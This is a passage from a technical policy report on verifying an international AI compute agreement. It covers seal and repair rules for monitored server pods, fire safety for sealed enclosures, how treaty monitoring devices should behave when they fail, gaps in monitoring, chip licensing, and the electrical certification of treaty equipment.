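The failure did not involve treaty equipment, but CyrusOne had to bring in extra engineers and temporary cooling machines while it was still going on. In a monitored data center, the inspecting party would not know these people or machines, and some of them might have to go through sealed doors. An agreement should let them in immediately and have inspectors ask their questions after the building has cooled down.

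### How long a repair waits

A seal is a device that shows whether someone has opened something. It doesn't have to be strong. *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, a presentation by Hymel from Sandia, a US national laboratory, states that "Seals are not locks!" A technician can cut a seal in seconds, but the repair is delayed if a rule requires an inspector to be present when the seal comes off or to check the machine before it restarts.

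*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the main precedent for seals on AI hardware. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, so the method works on a large scale. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that seals and cameras let the agency inspect stored material less often, because an intact seal means the earlier count still holds. But servers have to be opened for repair when they break down, while many of the items the IAEA seals do not need to be opened.

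The computing time lost while repairs wait is:

accelerator-hours lost per day = repairs per day × accelerators switched off × hours of waiting

Suppose a cluster has 16,384 accelerators, like the one that trained Llama 3, in 32 sealed pods. Each pod holds eight racks, each rack holds eight servers, and each server has eight accelerators. We assume that one server in a thousand needs a hands-on repair each day, or about two repairs a day across the cluster. That is about a quarter of the rate at which Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly. The percentages are shares of the cluster's total computing time.

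| Wait for an inspector | Only the server is off (8) | The rack is off (64) | The pod is off (512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 (under 0.01%) | 128 (0.03%) | 1,024 (0.3%) |
| 4 hours | 64 (0.02%) | 512 (0.1%) | 4,096 (1%) |
| 24 hours | 384 (0.1%) | 3,072 (0.8%) | 24,576 (6%) |
| 72 hours | 1,152 (0.3%) | 9,216 (2%) | 73,728 (19%) |

The cost of a repair rule depends more on how much equipment the host has to switch off than on how long it stays off. Keeping one server off for three days costs about as much as keeping a whole pod off for one hour. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, a rule that keeps the pod off for 24 hours after each repair would cost about $49,000 a day.

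The most valuable rule would therefore be that a pod keeps running after someone breaks its seal. Similarly, the IAEA's older safeguards rules, reprinted in IAEA (2026), bar the agency from asking a state to stop operating a major nuclear plant unless the agency's Board explicitly decides to.

The left-hand column also assumes that the training run can continue without the broken server. If it can't, the host needs monitored spares. With two repairs a day and a three-day wait, six servers would be out of service on average. If breakdowns are independent, 11 spares would be enough about 98% of the time and would add only about 0.5% to the number of servers.

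### Seals that the host can break

Inspectors could live near the data center, but staffing one post day and night takes about five people. Letting the host's technicians break and replace the seals on camera would be cheaper.

Nuclear inspectors have tested a way to record the use of seals with no inspector present. In *Field Trial of the VACOSS-MIVS-Interface System*, Johnson, Richter and colleagues linked an electronic seal to a video camera, and the system automatically recorded when a plant operator attached or removed the seal. The trial took place in April 1989, during a shipment of spent fuel between two German sites. *The New Design of the VACOSS-S/MIVS Interface System* reports a further test at a German power plant in 1990, after which the testers recommended using the method in inspections.

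*Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where seals would be attached and removed about once a day for decades. It concludes that sending an inspector for every seal would overburden the IAEA. A single AI cluster with two repairs a day would create a similar workload.

However, *The NINO (No Inspector, No Operator system) cask-loading safeguards system*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, warned that seals the operator applies on camera might not be credible enough, and proposed a system that needed neither an operator nor an inspector. This objection is stronger for servers than for fuel casks, because a camera can show who opened a server but not whether every part inside it is the right one.

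Keeping sealed spare servers on site would avoid much of the disruption from repairs. Inspectors would check a batch of servers in advance and seal each one in a crate. When a server failed, the technician would open the pod on camera, swap in a spare, attach a new numbered seal and lock the broken server in a sealed box. Inspectors could examine the box on their next visit. The broken server may hold confidential data, so it should stay in the building, and the host should be able to watch the examination.

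The parties must also decide how much each seal covers. Sealing every server in this cluster would take 2,048 seals, and if 1% broke by accident each year, they would cause about 20 false alarms a year. Sealing each pod instead would take only 32. Technicians would have to open each pod about every 16 days, but they could fix several things per visit. Sealing groups of racks is probably better for the host if the group can keep running while the door is open. If it can't, the right-hand column of the table applies.

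All of this assumes that breaking a seal does no physical harm. Repairs would be far riskier with the self-destructing enclosure that Scher and Thiergart mention, because technicians would have to disarm it each time.

### Fire, escape and emergency entry

MIRI's design doesn't mention fire, so the host's fire engineers would have to work out the details from the rules for ordinary server rooms.

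The first problem is detecting a fire inside the enclosure. A box 6 meters long, 3.5 meters wide and 2.5 meters high would use about as much sheet metal as MIRI estimates, and would hold about 52 cubic meters of air. At 8.8 cubic meters per second, the fans would replace that air about every six seconds. Smoke from a burning part would go out through the exhaust duct and mix with the air of the whole hall, so a detector on the ceiling might take a long time to detect it. A detector that draws air through a thin pipe from inside the exhaust duct would respond much sooner.

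The enclosure's roof would also keep water from the ceiling sprinklers off the racks. American sprinkler rules generally require additional sprinklers under a fixed obstruction more than 4 feet (1.2 meters) wide, so the pod would need its own.

Many server rooms use an extinguishing gas, which has to reach a certain concentration and stay there for several minutes. If the ducts take their air from the hall and the gas fills the whole hall, the fans will pull it into the enclosure. If the ducts lead somewhere else, the fans would blow the gas out within seconds. The enclosure would then need its own gas supply and dampers to close the ducts, and the racks would have to shut down before the gas was released. The system should wait for two detectors to trigger, so that one faulty detector can't shut down a pod. A tight enclosure also needs a relief vent, because the added gas raises the pressure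 inside.

Anyone working inside the enclosure must be able to leave without a key. The door should open outward with a push, and its seal should be weak enough for that push to break it. Metal walls muffle alarms and block phones and radios, so the enclosure needs its own siren, emergency light and wired telephone. Any jamming devices should switch off when the fire alarm sounds, because otherwise firefighters' radios may fail just outside an open door.

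Firefighters need keys at the building entrance, a plan showing every enclosure, and a power cutoff switch outside each one. The agreement should state that breaking a seal in an emergency is never a violation in itself. Cameras with their own batteries can record who goes in, and inspectors can check the racks and replace the seals afterward.

The inspectors also have to follow the building's safety rules. According to IAEA guidance, states already give the agency the health and safety procedures that its inspectors must follow at each plant. Planning equipment jointly and early reduces its impact on a plant's operations, according to the same guidance. For an AI pod, that planning should include a drill with the local fire service, with the doors sealed, before the racks go into use.

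## What should happen when the monitoring equipment fails

A monitoring device can be designed to fail open, which leaves the data center running unmonitored, or to fail closed, which stops the power, traffic or computation it monitors. Failing open is better for most treaty equipment, as long as the inspecting party learns of the fault quickly and has some way to check what it missed.

AI treaty equipment has no failure record yet, so the failure rate below comes from the IAEA's cameras at nuclear plants. The switching times are typical of commercial network equipment.

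### Two meanings of "open"

To an electrician, an open breaker passes no current, so an electrician who reads that a power device must "fail open" could install one that cuts the power when it fails. The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" are confusing in networking too, because a copper tap that fails open does so by closing a relay. The technical parts of an agreement should avoid both terms and describe the result, for example "if the tap loses power, traffic continues."

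### Getting traffic past a dead device

A passive tap has no switch that must operate when the power fails. Niagara Networks, which makes taps, says its passive models continue to pass both the traffic and the monitoring copy during a power failure, while its active models pass only the traffic. The monitor connected to a passive tap still needs its own power.

Some active taps for copper cables contain a relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds in position. When the power fails, the relay springs back and connects the incoming cable directly to the outgoing one. Gigamon's *Understanding Network TAPs*, a manufacturer's paper from 2019, explains that the machines at each end then renegotiate the link and lose a few packets, which ordinary internet protocols resend. Faster networks are more prone to side effects such as routing changes.

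On fiber, an optical bypass switch does the same job by moving a tiny mirror or prism. The host should order a non-latching switch, which returns to the bypass position by itself when the power fails. A latching switch would stay where it was and keep sending light into a dead device.

These switches typically take 1 to 10 milliseconds. On a 400-gigabit link, a 10-millisecond break loses up to:

400 billion × 0.01 ÷ 8 = 500 megabytes

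The receiver also loses its lock on the signal, so the link drops and usually takes up to a few seconds to come back. A training run survives if its software is still retrying when the link returns. Depending on its settings, the software may give up after half a second or keep trying for half a minute.

The link may also fail to come back because the light is too dim. A working active tap sends out a fresh signal at full strength, but in bypass the original light has to travel the whole way. A 500-meter link with four connections has about 1.4 dB to spare. A bypass switch that loses 1 dB, with two plug-in connections that lose 0.35 dB each, would exceed that margin with a total loss of 1.7 dB. Splicing the switch in would reduce the loss to about 1.2 dB. The host should test every link in bypass mode before accepting the equipment.

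If a device crashes but still has power, the relay doesn't move. Bypass equipment therefore sends small test packets, called heartbeats, through the device and switches to the bypass if they stop coming out. If it sends one heartbeat a second and switches after three misses, the link is down for about three seconds. Sending one every 10 milliseconds cuts that to 30 milliseconds, but makes the equipment more likely to bypass a device that is only briefly busy.

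| Mechanism | Time to switch | Effect on the host's link | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive splitter | None | None | Continues while the monitor has power |
| Relay on copper | A few milliseconds | Drops, usually back within seconds | Lost |
| Optical bypass switch | 1–10 milliseconds | Drops, usually back within seconds | Lost |
| Bypass triggered by heartbeats | 30 milliseconds to 3 seconds in the examples above | Drops, usually back within seconds | Lost |
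| Duplicate device on a parallel path | Often under a second | One path drops and the other takes over | Continues |

Only the splitter and the duplicate preserve both the traffic and the evidence. The duplicate has to be on a parallel path, because if the traffic passes through two fail-closed devices in a row, a failure in either one stops it.

### Why the two sides want opposite things

With fail-open equipment, a fault in a cheap device does the host little harm. The inspecting party worries that a fault at a convenient moment could hide forbidden work. Cankaya points out that the party would notice the gap, because the hashes would stop arriving. But it wouldn't know what the machines did during the gap, and a host that can blame every gap on a malfunction has less reason to fear getting caught.

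Fail-closed equipment prevents unobserved work, but it also means a software bug or dead power supply in the treaty equipment can stop the machines. The inspecting party could halt a rival's data center by withholding a spare part or sending a faulty update. Even if it never did, the host's government would have to plan for the possibility.

The IAEA's equipment is essentially fail-open, because a reactor keeps running when a camera breaks. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the most desirable combination of seals and cameras meets its objectives at acceptable cost and with minimum intrusion into routine operations.

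Failing closed does make sense for confidential results. In Cankaya's design, processors that different parties trust each rerun samples of the host's work, and no result leaves the building unless the processors agree. If a processor breaks, the inspecting party has to wait for the answer, but the host's AI machines keep running.

### Counting the unobserved hours

The expected monitoring gap is:

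unobserved hours per year = devices × failures per device per year × hours to repair

*Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment* (Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues) reports one failure in 170 unit-months of field tests on the IAEA's first digital cameras. That is one failure per 124,100 device-hours, or about 7% of devices per year. Because this estimate is based on a single failure, the true rate could easily be several times higher.

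At this rate, 500 devices would have about 35 failures a year. If each repair took 24 hours, the inspecting party would lose 847 device-hours, or about 0.02% of the total. If every device had an independent duplicate, monitoring would stop only when both were down:

unobserved hours per year = devices × 8,760 × (hours to repair ÷ hours between failures)²

| Repair time | One device per link | With an independent duplicate | With a duplicate, if 5% of failures hit both |
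|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 141 hours | 16 seconds | 7 hours |
| 24 hours | 847 hours | 10 minutes | 42 hours |
| 72 hours | 2,541 hours | 1.5 hours | 128 hours |

On paper, a duplicate reduces the 24-hour figure about 5,000-fold. If just one failure in 20 hits both devices, the improvement is only 20-fold.

Identical devices can share a fault, as the IAEA found with its cameras. After installation began in 1998, some cameras started to record wrong dates and lose their settings. The designer suspected a timing circuit and released new firmware, but upgraded cameras failed in the same way. In August 2000, a laboratory reproduced all the symptoms by bombarding a camera with neutrons. The IAEA's specification had not mentioned radiation, although some of the cameras were in places with high levels of it. A backup camera of the same model would have had the same weakness. According to Pepper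 and colleagues, finding and fixing the problem cost the US support program more than $500,000, in addition to the cost of the independent tests. Data centers don't have that kind of radiation, but a hot enclosure or a firmware bug could cause a whole batch of taps to fail in the same way.

A better kind of duplicate is a second device that works independently of the first and can't fail in the same way. According to a 2011 IAEA equipment guide, the agency often uses such pairs, such as a seal and a camera, where nuclear material is hard to reach. A data center could similarly combine a network tap with a power meter. If the tap failed, the meter wouldn't replace the missing traffic record, but it would show whether the machines were busy.

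The formula assumes a constant failure rate. Hooper and Kerr (1984) made the same assumption for an earlier generation of cameras in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*. They found that the number of pictures a camera had taken was a more useful measure than its hours of service. Likewise, the amount of data written to a traffic recorder's disks may matter more than the recorder's age.

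Whether the host can tolerate a fail-closed design depends on how it uses the machines. If each of the 500 devices served its own inference pod, 847 lost hours would be 0.02% of the host's pod-hours for the year. If a single training run needed all 500 devices, each failure would stop the whole run, and the same 847 hours would be almost a tenth of the year.

### Alarms, allowances and grace periods

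*Containment and Surveillance* (2008) sets the standard that a device should work without failure for as long as the inspector is away, which might be three months. At the cameras' failure rate, a single device has about a 98% chance of lasting that long. Of 500 devices, about nine would fail in that time, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 7,000. An agreement therefore needs rules for gaps in monitoring from the first day.

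The cheapest improvement is an automatic alarm. If nobody noticed a dead device until the next quarterly visit, the average gap in monitoring would be about 45 days, and 500 devices would lose about 38,600 hours of monitoring a year instead of 847. According to the IAEA guide, one of the agency's uranium enrichment monitors sends a status report twice a day and an alarm if it develops a fault. A network tap that sends hashes continuously could reveal a fault within seconds.

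Backup power and local storage prevent other gaps. One IAEA camera system runs for about 48 hours without outside power. If the line to the inspecting party fails, a tap can store its hashes and send them later. A pod that sends out 96 megabytes per second, with one 32-byte hash per 100 packets, produces less than 2 gigabytes of hashes a day.

The agreement could also allow a fixed amount of unmonitored time. Cankaya proposes a similar allowance for faults in the verification equipment, which would raise suspicion only if they exceeded an agreed rate. If 35 failures were expected each year, an honest host would exceed an allowance of 50 failures in fewer than 1% of years. The parties would need to measure the real failure rate first, because if it were twice as high as expected, an honest host would exceed the allowance nearly every year.

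How long a monitoring gap is tolerable depends on what the host could do in that time. The IAEA similarly bases its detection deadlines for nuclear material on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA glossary lists this time as 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

A one-day monitoring gap at a single pod of 512 accelerators does little to weaken a limit on large training runs. The gap covers 12,288 accelerator-hours, and about 1,700 such gaps would be needed to match the 54 days of Llama 3's training that Meta documented. The allowance for unmonitored time should therefore be set in accelerator-hours, with a separate limit on how many pods can be unmonitored at once. A rule against certain uses of a model is much harder to protect this way, because a single forbidden request takes seconds.

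*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) advises AI researchers to avoid worst-case thinking about verification. It describes the IAEA's core purpose as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. By that standard, a monitoring gap too short to hide a significant violation does not justify stopping a data center.

Longer gaps need a firmer response. The host could have a grace period to repair the device, and would then have to reduce the pod's work. An inference pod might drop to half power, which the power meter could confirm. A training run could save a checkpoint and pause.

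The length of the grace period matters a lot. If repairs take 24 hours on average and their durations follow an exponential distribution, 35 failures a year would lead to:

| Grace period | Repairs that overrun | Forced reductions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 37% | 13 |
| 72 hours | 5% | 1.8 |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.03 |

Three days seems reasonable for a training limit if there are spare devices on site. The three days should exclude any time the host spends waiting for the inspecting party to send a part or approve a repair. Otherwise, the inspecting party could force a slowdown by responding slowly.

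### Checking what happened during a gap

Cameras and seals give the IAEA an unbroken record of nuclear material between inspections, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes this as "the ultimate assurance" that nobody has diverted the material from peaceful use.

When something interrupts the monitoring record, the state normally has to notify the IAEA by the fastest means available. The IAEA glossary gives the example of a seal broken by accident or in an emergency. It adds that such a fault does not necessarily mean that nuclear material is missing. To find out whether any is, inspectors verify the material itself again.

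Re-verifying nuclear material after inspectors lose access can take years. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, inspectors could not reach much of the nuclear material. By the end of 2019, they had re-verified about 83% of it, according to IAEA (2020), and the rest was still inaccessible at the three damaged reactors. In the meantime, the agency used remote cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice inspections to make sure nobody could remove material without its knowledge.

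Sometimes the missing record can't be replaced. In September 2021, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors examined four cameras from an Iranian centrifuge workshop. One was in pieces, and its recording unit and storage medium were missing. Bloomberg (2021) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as writing that the agency was "not in a position to recover continuity of knowledge" about what the cameras had recorded.

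Monitoring AI is more like monitoring the workshop than monitoring stored fuel. Inspectors can recount the chips after a gap, but a finished computation may leave nothing to count. The parties therefore need to keep as much evidence as possible while the device is down.

When the monitoring equipment fails, the host can provide some of the missing record. In Cankaya's design the host already recomputes the tap's hashes, so during a gap it could send its own to the inspecting party as the traffic flows. The host could still leave traffic out, but it couldn't rewrite the hashes it had already sent.

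A passive splitter ahead of an active gateway would give stronger evidence. If the gateway failed and traffic bypassed it, the splitter would still send a copy to a sealed recorder inside the building. At 96 megabytes per second, a day of traffic is 8.3 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. The inspecting party would get its hashes late, and the gateway couldn't strip hidden signals from that day's traffic.

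Afterward, the parties can rerun a random sample of the recorded work. By Cankaya's figures, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% are false. Sampling can't find work that the host left out of the record, so the inspecting party should also compare the declared work with the power reading, though this is only a rough check. If doubts remain, the parties could fall back on a memory wipe.

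The IAEA also uses a narrow version of fail-closed that would suit AI. Its glossary describes a system that compares an operator's declarations with sensor data, then notifies the operator that it can take an irreversible step, such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut. An AI agreement could similarly bar the host from deleting records or removing servers from a pod while the pod's monitor is down. The servers would keep running, and the evidence would be intact when the monitor was working again.

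### Chips that stop without a renewed license

Under proposals for offline licensing, an AI chip would work only while it held a valid license, a small signed file that permits a certain period or amount of computation. Staff could carry the file into the building, so the chip would never need to contact a regulator. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down, which makes the design fail-closed. The main advantage of licensing is that it would also restrict chips that had left the monitored building.

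The best-known case against such controls is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The company was under pressure from two governments. A US lawmaker had proposed mandatory location checks and boot restrictions for AI chips to prevent smuggling into China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Chinese regulators had summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, and the post came out in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

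Reber argues that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers would eventually find, and that the same chips also run medical scanners and air traffic systems. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have serious flaws. He prefers optional monitoring software that customers control.

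Part of this argument doesn't apply to offline licensing. Both governments would know about the license and agree to it, so it wouldn't be a secret backdoor. Nobody could send a command to stop a chip before its license ran out. The Clipper Chip is a weak comparison, because it was designed to give access to private messages. Software that the host can switch off is of little use to a rival government.

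The concern about a single point of failure is much harder to answer. Whoever controls the signing key can stop every chip by refusing to renew its credentials, and losing the key would also stop them all. Expired credentials already cause large outages. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day.

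Faults in individual chips' licensing circuits would also add up. If each circuit wrongly stopped its chip once per 10 million hours, a synchronous run on 16,384 chips would stop about every 25 days.

Better rules could reduce these risks. If each license lasted 90 days and the host renewed it every 30, the host would have at least 60 days to fix a failed renewal. The license could require signatures from any two of three parties: the host's government, the inspecting party and a neutral body. No single party could then block a renewal, and the host couldn't approve its own. If a license did expire, the chip could slow down before it stopped.

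Even so, NVIDIA's objection seems strong enough to rule out licensing as the normal response to a failed monitor. At a known site, external taps and meters can detect most of the same violations, and they can't shut the site down. Licensing is easier to defend for chips that inspectors can't reach, which is a different problem from keeping a monitored data center running.

### The best choice for each device

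The bandwidth limiter is the strongest case for an automatic restriction, because if it let all traffic through when it failed, a group of chips could join a larger training run. To keep the host connected, a relay could switch the group to an ordinary 10-megabit link until someone replaced the limiter. That link can carry at most 1.25 megabytes per second, which is close to the 1-megabyte cap in MIRI's tests and enough for answers in a compact format.

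| Device | What should happen when it fails | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp-on power sensor | Power continues | A second sensor of a different make on the main feeders |
| Passive tap | Traffic continues if the monitor fails; if the splitter breaks, the host may reconnect the old cable | Immediate notice, spare monitors on site |
| Active tap or gateway | A duplicate takes over; if both fail, traffic bypasses them for a limited time | A splitter and sealed recorder ahead of the gateway |
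| Bandwidth limiter | Traffic continues over a slow link | A replacement on site |
| Power-line filter | The rack runs on its other cables; the host may fit a plain cable temporarily | Spare capacity, immediate notice |
| Enclosure or seal | Machines keep running | Cameras, then a new seal and a check of the contents |
| Cluster that reruns samples | Results stay inside; the host's AI machines keep running | Stored records to check later |
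| Chip license, if an agreement includes one | The chip slows down after a long warning period | Early renewal, two of three signatures |

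## Electrical and fire certification of foreign-supplied equipment

A treaty meter can be illegal to install even if it is accurate and leaves the power on when it fails. Each country decides who must confirm that electrical equipment won't shock a technician or start a fire, and approval in one country often doesn't count in another. Treaty equipment is also harder to certify because the inspecting party may not want anyone in the host country to know exactly what is inside.

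No laboratory appears to have certified a device for an AI treaty, so the best guides are the rules for ordinary electrical products, the practice of chemical and nuclear inspectors, and an inquiry into utility meters that caught fire in Canada.

### One meter in three markets

Suppose the inspecting party supplies a power meter for the host's electricians to mount in a distribution panel. The meter has clamp-on current sensors, fused voltage wires and a network port.

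In the United States, most electrical equipment in a workplace needs approval from a nationally recognized testing laboratory, a private body that the workplace safety agency OSHA has vetted. According to OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), the laboratory tests a sample, inspects the factory, and then lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on each unit. This certification is called a listing. The laboratory keeps returning to the factory to check that new units match the sample, so a rival state's meter factory would need to admit the laboratory's inspectors as long as production continued.

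OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency has authority over employers, not manufacturers. So if the meter has no valid mark, the host breaks the rules and risks a penalty, even though the inspecting party chose the meter.

The local electrical inspector can also refuse the installation. Continental Control Systems described cases in which inspectors asked for the conditions attached to a current transformer's approval, found that the transformer was not approved for installation in the field, and rejected the job. The 2017 edition of the US electrical code began requiring listed sensors for this kind of work, so both the meter and the clamps need a listing.

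In the European Union, the manufacturer approves its own meter. It tests the design against the Low Voltage Directive, which covers shock and fire, and the Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive, which covers interference. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and keeps a technical file for the authorities. This is the quickest route, but the manufacturer may be a company in a rival state, which the host has little reason to trust. An agreement should therefore require an independent test report even where European law doesn't. In the United States, OSHA does not accept the CE mark as approval.

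China requires certification for products in a government catalogue. For ceramic tiles, for example, the national accreditation body lists a laboratory test, an initial factory inspection and follow-up inspections (CNAS, 2026). The catalogue includes servers and many kinds of switchgear, but a stand-alone meter may fall outside it, and billing meters come under separate measurement rules. A meter built into a switch cabinet could be treated differently from the same meter in its own box. The host should get a written ruling before the meter ships.

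| Market | Who confirms that the meter is safe | Factory inspections | Likely problem for a treaty meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recognized laboratory, then the local electrical inspector | Before approval and regularly afterward | The laboratory needs lasting access to a foreign factory |
| European Union | The manufacturer | None required for most equipment of this kind | The host has to trust a rival state's company |
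| China | A certification body, if the product is in the catalogue | Usually, for catalogue products | Uncertainty over which rules apply |

All three markets also limit radio interference and have extra approval rules for equipment that transmits by radio. A treaty meter should therefore send its data by cable. The host would probably insist on this anyway, to be sure the meter was not transmitting anything else.

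The host's property insurer can make approval of a meter a condition of coverage, even though it has no legal power to approve one. The insurer FM, for example, publishes guidance on protecting data centers and owns a testing laboratory. Losing coverage could hurt the host more than a fine, so the insurer should see the plans early.

### Which standards apply

The standard depends on what the device mainly does. A power meter normally comes under IEC 61010-1, the international standard for measuring equipment. A network tap or gateway is communications equipment, so it comes under IEC 62368-1. If one box does both jobs, the parties should ask the laboratory, before they finish the design, which standard it will use.

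| Standard | What it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61010-1 | Safety of measuring, control and laboratory equipment | Third edition (2010), amended 2016; second amendment in draft |
| IEC 62368-1 | Safety of computing, communications and audio-video equipment | 2023 |
| UL 2808 | Submeters and current sensors inside electrical panels, in the US and Canada | First edition (2020), revised July 2025 |
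| UL 2735 | Safety of utility meters up to 600 volts | August 2025 |
| NFPA 75 | Fire protection of computer equipment and the rooms it is in | 2024, though some cities enforce older editions |

For the meter in this example, UL 2808 is the most relevant American standard. According to UL's *Energy Monitoring Equipment* (2025), it covers sensors for direct current up to 1,500 volts, which includes those for the planned 800-volt racks. However, it covers use only in air between 0 and 40 °C unless the sensor is marked otherwise. Air that enters a rack at 27 °C and warms by 15 °C comes out at 42 °C, so a sensor without such a marking would be outside its approved range behind the rack. A sensor on the supply side of the building's main breaker also needs a "Service Entrance" marking, which matters because the utility entrance is the best place to start metering.

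UL 2808 doesn't cover accuracy. A listed sensor could be safe and still read 5% low, so the parties need a separate accuracy certificate.

Electrical approval doesn't show that the meter is safe to connect to a network. The IEC's draft amendment to *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control, and laboratory use* (2025) explicitly leaves cybersecurity to other standards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to impose security duties on makers of connected products from December 2027, but until then a meter could carry every safety mark and still let an intruder into the host's network.

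NFPA 75 addresses the room more than the meter, so it matters most for enclosures, which can interfere with smoke detectors and sprinklers. But even a small meter requires new cable, and American codes generally require cable that produces little smoke and limits the spread of flame in spaces used to circulate the building's air.

### Test reports that cross borders

Under the CB scheme, a manufacturer doesn't have to start again in every country. A laboratory in one country tests the product against an international standard, and certification bodies elsewhere use its report to issue their own marks. IECEE, the international body that runs the scheme, describes the ideal in *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* as "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable." It had 54 member countries and 577 testing laboratories at the last count, according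 to Nemko's *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available* (2026). Members issued 134,403 certificates in 2025, 7.4% more than the year before, so trade disputes have not stopped the scheme from working.

Under the scheme, a second country's certification body typically requires little or no retesting, according to the testing company Intertek. Countries can add their own requirements, and Intertek recommends asking the first laboratory to test for these as well.

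However, a CB report isn't permission to install the equipment. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2025) state that a CB investigation leads neither to a safety certification nor to the right to use a UL mark. A country can also be an active IECEE member without recognizing certificates for meters, because the rules published by IECEE (2025) require only that it have a way to recognize certificates for at least three standards.

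The bigger gap for this meter is that the CB scheme works with international standards, and UL 2808 is North American. American laboratories used to certify energy monitors under the US version of IEC 61010-1. When UL 2808 replaced it for these products, Intertek told manufacturers their monitors needed a full evaluation under the new standard by July 2022. A foreign meter could face the same evaluation even with a perfect CB report.

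### Field evaluation for one-off equipment

Certifying a product type makes little sense if the parties need only three devices of that type. Engineers can instead do a field evaluation, examining each device where it will operate. According to UL Solutions' *Field Evaluation Services*, the engineers review documents, inspect the construction, check that the device suits the installation, run tests and write a report. If the device passes, they attach a label. The company does these evaluations at data centers, among other sites.

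The local authority decides whose evaluation to accept. ANSI's *NFPA 790/791 Field Evaluation Body Program* warns that even a nationally recognized laboratory is not automatically acceptable. In Irvine, California, the laboratory must send the city its preliminary findings and then a full report before the final inspection. The label gives the address and location, according to the City of Irvine, so a host that moved the meter to another building would probably need a new evaluation.

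Field evaluation is limited to tests that leave the device working. UL's *Electrical Connections* (2011) lists checks of insulation, leakage current, earth connections and temperature rise. A certification laboratory can also short-circuit parts of a sample to see whether it catches fire. Field evaluation is therefore reasonable for a few meters at the utility entrance but a poor choice for 500 identical taps, because each would need a visit and would be tested less thoroughly than a single sample in a laboratory.

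OSHA also accepts equipment made for a particular customer if the manufacturer determines from its own test data that the equipment is safe and the employer keeps the data available for OSHA to inspect. A treaty meter might qualify, but the host would then hold test data on a device whose inner workings the inspecting party wants to keep secret.

### Opening a device that is meant to stay closed

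A safety laboratory can't approve a sealed device. Element, another testing company, asks for a sample, circuit diagrams and a list of components. The inspecting party may worry that the host would obtain these and find it easier to falsify the readings. The host worries that a device nobody in its country has opened may do more than measure power.

Refusing to let evaluators see inside a meter would probably block its installation. When UL Solutions can't fully evaluate a device in the field, it tells both the client and the local authority what it could not check (UL Solutions, 2024). An inspector who learns that the inside of the meter was not checked has an obvious reason to reject it.

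The best solution is probably to divide the meter in two. One part would contain everything that can shock someone or start a fire: the voltage terminals, fuses, current inputs and power supply. Its design would be open to both sides and the laboratory. The other part would be a small sealed module that signs the readings and draws a few watts from the first part. IEC 62368-1 puts circuits limited to 15 watts in its lowest fire-risk class. The laboratory might still want to see the module's circuit board and any battery, but it would have little reason to ask for the software or the signing keys.

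This would satisfy the safety laboratory, but not a host that fears hidden functions. A separate security examination would have to check for them, under rules on what the examiners may tell each side.

### Changes that cancel an approval

An approval applies to a particular design. OSHA warns that repairs, refurbishment or modifications that change a product's design or features, even inadvertently, void the approval. A manufacturer that substitutes a cheaper capacitor during a shortage could therefore leave the host with unapproved meters.

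Whether a firmware update needs new safety tests depends on what it changes. An update that fixes an encryption flaw may not affect electrical safety, but one that changes when a relay opens could. The manufacturer should rely on safety hardware that firmware can't change, such as fuses and temperature cutoffs. The laboratory could then agree in advance which kinds of update need no new tests. It could also approve alternative parts from the start, so that a shortage wouldn't require a new application.

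The inspecting party could void an equipment approval by modifying the product, for example by opening an ordinary listed meter to add a tamper sensor and filling the case with resin. iDigHardware (2024), a website about door hardware and building codes, quotes UL's position that once someone modifies a product outside the factory, only a UL field evaluation can determine whether it still meets UL's requirements. The manufacturer should therefore add such features in the factory, as part of the listed design. A numbered seal on the outside of the case is unlikely to affect the approval.

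The same rule applies to the host's own equipment. Drilling through the door of a listed switchboard or replacing a server's network card could put that product's listing in doubt. The local authority decides whether the change is significant enough to need an evaluation. Clamps listed under UL 2808 should cause the least trouble, because the standard covers sensors that electricians add to existing panels. The meter can go in a separate box beside the panel. Power-line filters and inline taps are harder to add without altering existing equipment.

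Warranty coverage is separate from safety certification and depends on the contract between the host and its supplier. A manufacturer could accept that a modified rack is safe and still refuse to repair it for free. Before installation, the host should get written consent from each supplier that names the exact device and where it will go. For new racks, the supplier should preferably fit the device at the factory.

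Approvals can also end because a standard changes. UL Solutions says that if a manufacturer doesn't submit a design that meets the new requirements, the product loses its certification when those requirements take effect. Meters already in service should be unaffected, since UL says its mark applies to the product as it left the factory. But replacements built later couldn't carry the mark. The European version of the IEC 61010-1 amendment is due in March 2027, so an agreement meant to last ten years should include a budget for recertification.

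### How chemical and nuclear inspectors handle it

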